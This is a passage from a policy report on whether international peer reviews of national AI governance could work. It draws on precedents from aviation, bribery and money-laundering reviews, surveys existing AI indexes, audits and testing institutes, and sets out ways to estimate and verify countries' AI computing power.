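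ICAO cannot ground an airline, but countries can keep foreign airlines out. The US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed foreign regulators since 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also can't sell seats on that country's flights under their own names. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines, including in some cases every airline a country licenses.

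Thailand faced several of these consequences in 2015. After an ICAO audit found serious problems early that year, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, even before ICAO published its warning in June. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai government created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

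Downgrades also hurt larger countries. The FAA lowered Mexico's aviation safety rating from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could. Such a penalty can therefore benefit companies in the country that imposes it, which gives the penalized government a reason to suspect that country's motives. The penalty also has little effect on a country whose airlines don't fly to the United States.

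It is much harder to show that the audits prevent accidents. Countries with better audit scores tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports. Accidents are so rare that comparing a country's record before and after an audit is seldom useful. A country with 100,000 flights a year and one accident per million flights has about one accident every ten years. Flying has become much safer worldwide since the 1990s, but so many things improved at once that nobody can say how much the audits contributed.

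Serious AI accidents may be rarer still, so AI reviewers would need to study near misses and smaller failures, as aviation investigators do.

### Bribery: pressure on Britain

Under the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, countries must punish their own companies for bribing foreign officials. A working group of the member countries reviews each member in turn, and no member can refuse. Two other countries lead each review and hear from lawyers, journalists and campaigners as well as officials. The reviewed country can argue with the conclusions but can't veto them. The group publishes its report but can't fine anyone.

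Britain joined the convention but relied on old bribery laws that made it very hard to convict a company. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, over sales to Saudi Arabia. The government said continuing would endanger national security, because the Saudis might stop sharing intelligence on terrorism.

The working group criticized the decision within weeks and sent a team back to Britain in 2008 for an extra review. That October it said it was disappointed and seriously concerned that Britain had still not changed its laws. The group could not punish Britain, but it warned that British companies' business partners and the international development banks might need to check those companies more carefully.

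Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The act made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery and is one of the strictest laws of its kind. The review surely helped, but it was not the only pressure. Britain's own law reform body had drafted a bill, the press had followed the BAE case closely, and American prosecutors were investigating the company, which agreed in 2010 to pay the United States $400 million.

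The British government accepted a new law for future cases but would not reopen the Saudi investigation, because it believed its security was at stake.

Some evidence suggests that the bribery reviews changed how companies behave. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam, using a method that let managers admit to bribery without identifying themselves. After the working group began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, bribery fell among companies from member countries relative to those from non-member countries. This is a better test than counting new laws, but it covers only the companies' behavior in Vietnam.

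### Who makes a bad review expensive?

In all these fields, the reviewers mainly supply a judgment, and others decide what to do with it. Banks can charge more for a transfer or close an account, aviation authorities can refuse new flights, and business partners can ask more questions before signing a contract. A small review body can therefore have a large effect without any power to punish, as long as someone with that power cares about its findings.

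Companies and regulators need a reason to act on a bad review. Banks screen customers from risky countries because their own regulators punish them if they don't. Morse mentions a $1.1 billion fine against Standard Chartered for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Airline regulators want to protect passengers who land at their own airports. Without such a motive, a company would usually prefer to make the sale.

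Powerful countries are harder to penalize because others depend on them. A bank can give up its business in a small island state, but it can't easily do without the dollar. Banks have pulled back much more drastically from small, poor countries. In the Caribbean, Morse says, local banks that once had four or five international partners may now have only one, and for a time no international bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. The FATF was only one of several causes of these withdrawals, and it had no power to order the banks to return.

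### What could play this role in AI?

The most obvious penalty for a bad review would be reduced access to chips. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them. Manufacturers, or the governments that license exports, could ask for more assurances before a sale to a country with a bad review. This would matter a great deal to countries that import all their chips, but little to the United States, which controls much of the supply. China has already lost much of this access because of American export controls imposed since 2022, and has been building its own chips in response.

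Cloud companies could play a role closer to that of banks. A few firms, most of them American, rent out much of the world's computing power, and they could check customers from countries with bad reviews more closely. But they earn money from every customer, so they would have little reason to turn business away unless their own governments held them responsible for what customers did.

Restricted market access is the only one of these penalties that might affect the leading countries. A government could require companies from a poorly reviewed country to undergo extra tests before selling AI services to hospitals or banks in its market. American and Chinese developers both want foreign customers, so they might ask for better oversight at home, as banks did in listed countries.

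Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, and the European Union followed the next day. The FAA, which had approved the plane, did not ground it until March 13. Foreign regulators can stop trusting even the most influential regulator and keep an American product out. But in this case they acted only after two crashes, when the evidence was hard to dispute.

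An AI review would more often call for government action before anyone had died. The United States has threatened tariffs over foreign rules for its technology companies, and it would probably regard extra tests for American models as another trade barrier. Restricting sales also wouldn't stop people from downloading openly released models.

A bad review could easily hurt the wrong people. A cloud company might decide that customers in a small, badly rated country bring in too little money to justify checking them, and close the accounts of hospitals and universities that pose no danger.

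## Which parts of an AI review already exist?

Several international organizations already collect information that an AI review would need. They know a fair amount about countries' AI policies, infrastructure and skills, but much less about the most capable models and how developers keep them safe. No worldwide body can require a government to answer questions about AI.

### How the OECD scores AI policy

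The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on February 19, is the most official attempt so far to put numbers on national AI policy. It builds on the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019. Five of the ten principles are recommendations for national policy, in which the OECD urges governments to:

- invest in AI research and development
- foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI
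- create rules and policies that support AI and work across borders
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labor market
- cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI

The index has one component for each recommendation and 28 indicators in all. To turn these into scores, OECD staff make the national data comparable, fill in missing values, convert the indicators to a common scale, weight them and combine them. A simplified example, with invented figures and methods common in such indices, shows how much these steps affect the scores.

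Suppose the component on the AI ecosystem has only two indicators, and one is the computing power that customers can rent from public clouds. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues estimate this in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* by counting cloud regions, the places where major providers run their hardware. Country A has 12 regions equipped for AI, country B has 5 and country C has 2. To convert the counts to a scale from 0 to 1, a statistician can subtract the lowest count from each and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Country B's score is then (5 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 0.3.

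If B scores 0.7 on the other indicator, access to public data, its score for the component is 0.5 with equal weights. If the statistician counts computing power three times as heavily, the score is 0.4. If B has no figure for public data, the statistician might use the average for similar countries. An average of 0.9 would give B a component score of 0.6 with equal weights. B's score can also fall without any change in B. If A opened ten more regions, B's score for computing power would drop from 0.3 to 0.15.

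An index can help a government find its weaknesses, but it is a poor basis for judging a country's conduct. The OECD does not intend its index as a ranking or as an absolute measure of how well a country has carried out the recommendations, and it asks users to consider each country's circumstances, though anyone can still sort the countries by score. Reviewers checking a country's progress would need to compare results from different years, but the OECD urges caution with such comparisons because the indicators and data may also have changed.

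The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Once comparable data exist, the OECD hopes to add other countries that have adopted its recommendation or belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD. That would add India but not China.

The index also has no component for the other five principles, which concern AI systems themselves and include robustness, security and safety. The OECD's *AI Index* described a more ambitious original plan, which drew on all ten principles, aimed to cover as many countries as possible, and was supposed to inform a review of the principles in 2024. The expert group ended up meeting eight times over two years. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the technical paper, the first edition contains results for 2023 and 2024. Those figures may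 be recent enough for education policy, but frontier developers have replaced their models several times since.

### What the IMF and UNESCO look at

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies, including China. It scores each one on digital infrastructure, labor policies and workers' skills, capacity for innovation, and regulation, mostly using other organizations' published data. The index measures how well an economy could use AI, not whether the country builds advanced models or keeps them safe. In the 2024 edition, Singapore and Denmark scored slightly higher than the United States.

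The Fund uses the index mainly to compare groups of countries. In October 2026, its managing director cited the index's finding that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*).

AI has also started to appear in the Fund's country work. For their consultations with Singapore in 2024 and South Korea in early 2025, IMF staff wrote background papers on how AI might affect jobs. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating AI as a "macro-critical transition". The paper gives its authors' views rather than the executive board's. But staff must already examine anything that significantly affects a country's economic stability, so they could use the paper's argument to raise AI with almost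 any government.

They could raise only a limited range of issues, though. The paper reports on a December 2025 workshop where participants considered how two scenarios of rapid AI progress over five years would affect growth, jobs, tax revenue and debt. Georgieva warns that incidents involving frontier models could damage confidence and threaten financial stability, but promises help only within the Fund's "core macroeconomic mandate".

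UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, writes reports on individual countries using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, research, education and infrastructure. The methodology helps governments carry out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO says 193 countries have adopted. Several dozen countries have started or completed an assessment.

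UNESCO usually prepares the report with the government and local experts. It released its report on India at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that UNESCO developed it with the IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law, and drew on consultations with more than 600 people. An American foundation supported the work, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. The same foundation supported the OECD.AI Index.

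The IndiaAI Mission is the government program that subsidizes computing power for Indian developers and helps pay for new Indian models. It therefore helped assess a field it exists to promote, much as Japan's nuclear regulator once sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This is less worrying in a report meant to help India plan than in one meant to reassure other countries. UNESCO can describe a named country's weaknesses and recommend improvements, and a government that helped write the recommendations may be more willing to follow them. But other governments have no formal role in the process, and a country can decline an assessment.

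Many other organizations publish AI indexes. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares nine of them and sorts most into two groups, those about development, adoption and preparedness and those about governance, ethics and democratic values. Even indexes of readiness often disagree. Levy Yeyati (2025) found average correlations between leading ones of only about 0.33 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. He argues that these indexes reward formal strategies and patents while overlooking practical uses of AI, which puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a disadvantage. Because the indexes disagree, a government that dislikes its score in one can often find a better score in another.

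### A joint audit in twelve countries

State audit offices check how governments spend public money and whether programs work. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve of them examined how well their governments were preparing for AI. Israel's office coordinated the work, and the others were from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. EUROSAI, the organization of European audit offices, presents the results in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026).

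The offices chose nine topics by vote and turned them into 92 questions. Some required a yes or no, others a number or a longer answer. Each office put the questions to its own government, but not all offices got an answer to every question. The coordinators then grouped the longer answers under common terms to compare them. Some answers were hard to group. Switzerland, for example, has a strategy for its federal administration, which is not quite the same as a national strategy.

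The auditors found that fewer than half the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Many were investing in computing power but measured it too differently for a close comparison. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts, and every government relied on outside companies for some of its cloud computing.

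National audit offices would be most useful to an international review for their access to government records. Most can legally demand records from their own government, a power no visiting foreign team would get. They can also criticize the government by name without starting a diplomatic dispute. A review body could ask audit offices to answer a common set of questions shortly before each visit, so that its team could compare their answers with the ministry's.

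This would work better in some countries than in others. The main American audit office works for Congress, whereas China's is part of the government it audits. Publication also varies. EUROSAI includes separate national reports from only six of the twelve countries and lists publication as unconfirmed for five others. The audit mainly covered governments' own plans and projects. An audit office that can inspect a ministry's files usually has no right to see a private developer's test results.

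### Do governments check whether their AI programs work?

A reviewer would want to know whether a government's AI programs achieve anything, but in 2022 most governments could not have shown that they did. Aaronson (2022), in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, examined what 61 countries and the European Union had entered in the OECD's online database of AI policies by the end of July that year. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the 780 initiatives that remained after she removed blank and duplicate entries.

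Aaronson found only four completed evaluations with a clear method, or about one for every 200 initiatives, and a fifth in progress. Most of the other documents described what a program was doing without testing whether it had met its goals. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because governments chose what to put in the database and did not list everything. Many of the programs were also too new to evaluate. Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017 and had evaluated it by 2020.

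The database has since grown to 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. Governments still submit entries voluntarily. OECD analysts help validate the entries, but the OECD does not check whether the policies work. Nobody appears to have repeated Aaronson's count, so it is unclear whether the share of evaluated programs has risen.

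France's audit office reviewed the country's AI research strategy in 2023 and its broader AI strategy in 2025. But EUROSAI reports that governments still do not consistently monitor and evaluate their AI projects, and those that do tend to measure efficiency more than risk or service quality. For instance, a tax office may know how many hours a chatbot saved its staff but not how often it gave taxpayers the wrong answer.

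The new policy toolkit includes a questionnaire that resembles the one IMF staff might send before a visit. Ministries mark each measure on a list, such as an AI strategy or an oversight body, as implemented, in progress, planned, or "No/Don't know". The tool then shows them what other countries have done about the gaps. A review would need to split "No/Don't know" into two answers, because not knowing whether anyone oversees AI is a different problem from knowing that nobody does.

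The OECD deliberately left numerical scores out of its toolkit. Officials who helped develop it in 2025 and 2026 consistently asked for guidance that would not rank them or enforce compliance with a single standard. Their requests are the best available evidence of what governments want from an international body that examines their AI policies, and they suggest that many would welcome a questionnaire but resist being scored.

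### Companies that report on themselves

Companies, rather than states, report under the main international arrangement that covers safety practices. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework through which developers can explain how they follow the code. They answer questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

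About 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, submitted reports in the first round. Companies have some commercial reasons to take part. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce describes reporting as a way to stand out from competitors and cope with differing national rules. That makes sense for a firm that sells to cautious business customers. A developer that had skipped its safety tests would have an incentive not to report, and could choose not to.

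Governments know that coverage is a weakness. According to the OECD, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI listed wider participation in the Hiroshima code and live data on computing power among their priorities.

These reports would save a review team a lot of time because they put companies' descriptions of their own safety practices in a common format. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and they do not show how well a particular country governs AI. For example, if an American developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the report does not show whether the American government requires the tests, checks them, or would find out if the company stopped.

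### Assessments of the whole world

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries have nominated advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and how well existing safeguards work. It can discuss a particular company's model but does not recommend policies or assess governments.

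The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task but a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two from the same country. The United States voted against appointing them. Each year the panel is to summarize existing research in a report that is relevant to policy without prescribing any and that excludes military uses. It can therefore warn governments of a growing danger, but it has no mandate to assess how well each government is handling it.

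The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. Governments, companies and researchers can compare their approaches there, and delegates can criticize other countries. But the Dialogue does not examine countries in turn, and governments do not have to reply to criticism, whereas the Universal Periodic Review requires each government to answer every recommendation.

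Only the government testing institutes examine frontier models directly. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes run similar tests on the same model and compare the results to improve their methods, but the network doesn't grade models or countries.

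Individual institutes already reach conclusions about named models. In September 2025, the American institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The findings were useful, and others could test DeepSeek's models themselves. But the institute belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American technology abroad, so the Chinese government had an easy reason to dismiss the findings. An international team could publish the same results with more credibility, especially if it tested American models in the same way.

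The institutes also know more than they publish. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Their findings are probably the most valuable information a government outside the developers' home countries could receive, but the institutes have no general duty to share them with other governments, and developers might stop cooperating if the institutes shared them.

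### What is missing

The existing bodies are least able to review the countries whose AI development matters most to everyone else. If they pooled everything they have, they could already write a decent report on how a country like Estonia or Latvia is preparing for AI, using its policies, some infrastructure data and an independent audit. They would know almost nothing about frontier models, but that would matter little because neither country develops one. For the United States, they would have test results for released models and voluntary reports from several developers, but no official account of what the government knows about unreleased models. They would have even less information about China.

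They also lack any equivalent of the IMF's duty to supply information. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information from developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU and evaluate the models itself. This power is unusually strong because it covers American and Chinese companies. But it applies to companies rather than governments, and the Commission uses it to enforce European law, not to inform the rest of the world.

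The table compares the parts of an IMF-style country review with the AI bodies and tools that come closest to providing them.

| Part of a country review | Closest existing arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire before a visit | OECD policy toolkit, UNESCO assessment | Questions about frontier models, and a duty to answer |
| Comparable national data | OECD.AI Index, IMF's AI Preparedness Index | Recent figures, and private developers' computing power |
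| Visit and talks with officials | UNESCO assessment, national audit offices | An independent international team with access to developers |
| Evidence on frontier capabilities | Government testing institutes and their network | China's participation, and a right to test unreleased models |
| Evidence on safety practices | Hiroshima reporting framework | Checks on the answers, and reports from every major developer |
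| Published advice to a named country | UNESCO country reports, national audits | A regular schedule, and coverage of the leading countries |
| Discussion by other governments | UN Global Dialogue | A session on each country, with a required reply |
| Assessment of the whole world | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Country reviews to draw on |
| Duty to take part and supply information | None worldwide; EU powers over companies in its market | A duty on states |

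## Could reviewers find out how much computing power a country has?

Reviewers could estimate most countries' AI computing power accurately enough to compare them, even with little help from governments. Outside researchers already do this, though their estimates are much less certain for China, where smugglers supply many of the chips. The estimates also show very little about what anyone uses the chips for.

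### Whose computing power counts

"A country's compute" can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips its developers use, including those they rent abroad. Economists face a similar choice. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts production inside a country's borders, while gross national product (GNP) counts what its residents and companies earn anywhere in the world. Ireland's GDP is far higher than its GNP because foreign multinationals make large profits there.

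The AI industry has similar gaps between what a country's companies do and what happens on its soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and compare the two. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location shows that a government controls the activity.

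DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is one of the five largest known AI data centers by power, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. DayOne is a Singaporean company. If a Chinese developer rented servers there, the same chips would count toward Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by ownership (if DayOne owned the servers) and China's by use.

A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the agency that runs American export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries.

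A review should report separate totals for the chips on a country's territory, the chips its organizations own, and the chips its developers use. A government can most easily inspect the chips on its territory, but the chips its developers use are a better guide to what they can build. Use is also the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership does not show who uses the chips, because most frontier developers train on chips they do not own.

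### Sales figures and customs records

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. They usually divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This kind of arithmetic is fast and, though imprecise, works well for AI models.

A few companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* describes how to estimate the number of chips sold by splitting that revenue among products, using executives' comments to investors, and dividing by an estimated average price. A company that earned $30 billion from a chip priced at $30,000 sold a million of them, but if the true price was $25,000, it sold 1.2 million. For Huawei, China's leading designer, Epoch AI relies directly on outside analysts' estimates of volume.

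This method is cheap and covers the whole world, but small mistakes can distort its totals. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, which implies a true total of roughly 20 million. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

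Company filings are a poor guide to where AI chips are. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent.

Customs records help fill this gap because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. Using customs data and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so a review that only counted chips would make its share of computing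 power look nearly twice as large.

Customs data miss chips that never cross a border. This matters little for now, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese production grew, customs data, one of the best sources on China's computing power, would become less useful.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would be almost seven times as large after two years, so reviewers who visited every other year would need quarterly updates.

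### How many chips have smugglers brought to China?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese law allows people to sell them there, so an exporter has more reason to hide a shipment than the importer does. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods changing hands in a third port, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. Reviewers with both countries' records could make this comparison for any pair of countries with little effort.

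Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say had gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

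Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assume that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of it. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2 million at 10 percent.

Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the evidence in CNAS (2025) was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates overlap, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk's started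 from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's second method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or produced roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including the smuggled chips, its total would be between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. A review that reported a single figure for China would be misleading, although even the highest figure is far below the United States' total.

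### Power connections and satellite images

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a city and has to get rid of the heat. Grid connections and building permits show how much power a site can draw. In much of the United States these records are public, so reviewers would need little more than time to collect them. In other countries, reviewers would need help from the government or the electricity company. The records can also mislead, because a company may reserve power years before it installs any chips, or generate some of its own.

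Satellite images show whether a data center has been built. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then combines the images with permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially informative because it is often visible from above and limits how many chips a building can run.

In September 2026 this work covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's older database of more than 500 chip clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent as of March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used the older data, put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. The customs data now give similar figures from different evidence, which makes both more believable.

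The missing 56 percent probably includes many small sites and many in secretive countries. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned data centers because they had too little information. But satellites can reveal a lot about a Chinese site once researchers know where to look. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

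### What a 500-megawatt site could do

Suppose satellite images and permits show that a site can draw 500 megawatts. An H100 chip uses up to 0.7 kilowatts. With the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling, a reasonable figure is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the site could power about 357,000 H100-equivalents.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training. This estimate assumes the developer gets 40 percent of that speed, because no training run keeps every chip fully busy. The site would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments' rules begin to apply, in about 700,000 seconds, or eight days.

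Each of these assumptions could be wrong. At four of the largest sites in Epoch AI's data, the computing equipment uses between about 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, bringing the total to about 1.0 to 1.9 kilowatts. The developer may also use the chips less efficiently than assumed, or the site may still be half empty.

| Assumptions | H100-equivalents | Days for a 10²⁶-operation run |
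|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kilowatts each, 40 percent of top speed | 357,000 | 8 |
| Newer chips at 1.0 kilowatt each | 500,000 | 6 |
| Less efficient site at 1.9 kilowatts each | 263,000 | 11 |
| 25 percent of top speed | 357,000 | 13 |
| Half the chips not yet installed | 179,000 | 16 |
| 1.9 kilowatts, 25 percent of top speed and half empty | 132,000 | 35 |

The slowest case takes six times as long as the fastest, but even then the developer finishes in about five weeks. Reviewers could therefore be confident that the site is big enough for such a run without knowing exactly how many chips it holds.

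Reviewers would be much less confident that no smaller site had done such a training run. A developer with 20,000 H100s could finish the same run in less than five months using only 28 megawatts, and a satellite survey could easily miss a data center of that size.

The calculation also doesn't show what the computing power is used for. The 500-megawatt site could be training a new model, answering questions from millions of customers, or renting a few thousand chips to each of a hundred companies. Reviewers might get some hints from the electricity company's readings, but not enough to be sure.

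### Cloud records and government declarations

Cloud companies know who pays for their chips, how many each customer rents and for how long. Their records are the best source on which countries' developers use a data center. If one customer rents 50,000 chips for three months, reviewers would have good reason to ask whether it is training a large model. The records may not identify the real customer behind a reseller or shell company, and they leave out developers that own their chips.

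Collecting the records would be inexpensive, but they contain trade secrets, and checking customers' identities properly takes work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without identity checks, the American government cannot know how China is using computing power. Companies could limit the burden by reporting only their largest customers.

A government can also declare its own total, but the figure may be hard to interpret. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The target equals roughly 10 million H100s if the ministry means 16-bit operations, but only about 5 million if it means 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

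A questionnaire should therefore ask for the number of chips of each model, their location, their owner and their main users. Reviewers could then calculate every country's total in the same way, and recalculate it if they later found a better unit. Compiling this list would take governments and companies more work than giving one number, but an honest declaration would be the only source that could cover all three definitions of national compute.

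### Do compute thresholds still make sense?

Reviewers would also want to know about the largest training runs, and some laws already use the size of these runs to decide which models need attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). The 500-megawatt site could perform that many operations in about 20 hours.

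The United States had a similar rule from October 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The rule on clusters would have given the government much of what it needed to answer a reviewer's questionnaire, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

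Training compute has always been a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable because better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that models trained at its proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would keep improving for this reason. A fixed threshold that covers the more capable models at first will therefore later miss some that are just as capable but were trained with less compute.

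Reinforcement learning makes the counting harder. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so this stage can look like ordinary use of a finished model from the outside. If one developer counts those operations and another leaves them out, their totals are not comparable.

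A finished model can also do more with more computing power, for example by reasoning for longer or running as many copies at once. Chips are improving especially fast at this work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. The two differ because the speed of running models also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed miss part of this growth. A country could also download an openly released model and run it on a large scale without training one.

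Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which is a big advantage over tests of a model. Training compute therefore makes sense as a trigger for closer examination. A government would tell reviewers about a very large run in advance and answer further questions. But it is a poor way to rank countries. For that, reviewers would do better to look at a country's total computing power and roughly how its developers divide it between training, research and serving customers.

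### How could reviewers check a declaration?

The simplest check is to compare two numbers that should match: the chips that manufacturers ship to a country, minus those that leave it or wear out, and the chips that data centers there report. For example, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not have gone to China, but an inspector would know to ask where they went.

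Inspectors can check a site's declaration by looking for a random sample of the declared chips' serial numbers on its racks. If 10 percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were missing, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, and inspectors would need to check around 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling declared sites can't reveal secret ones, though. Reviewers would need satellite images, power data, trade records and whistleblowers to find those.

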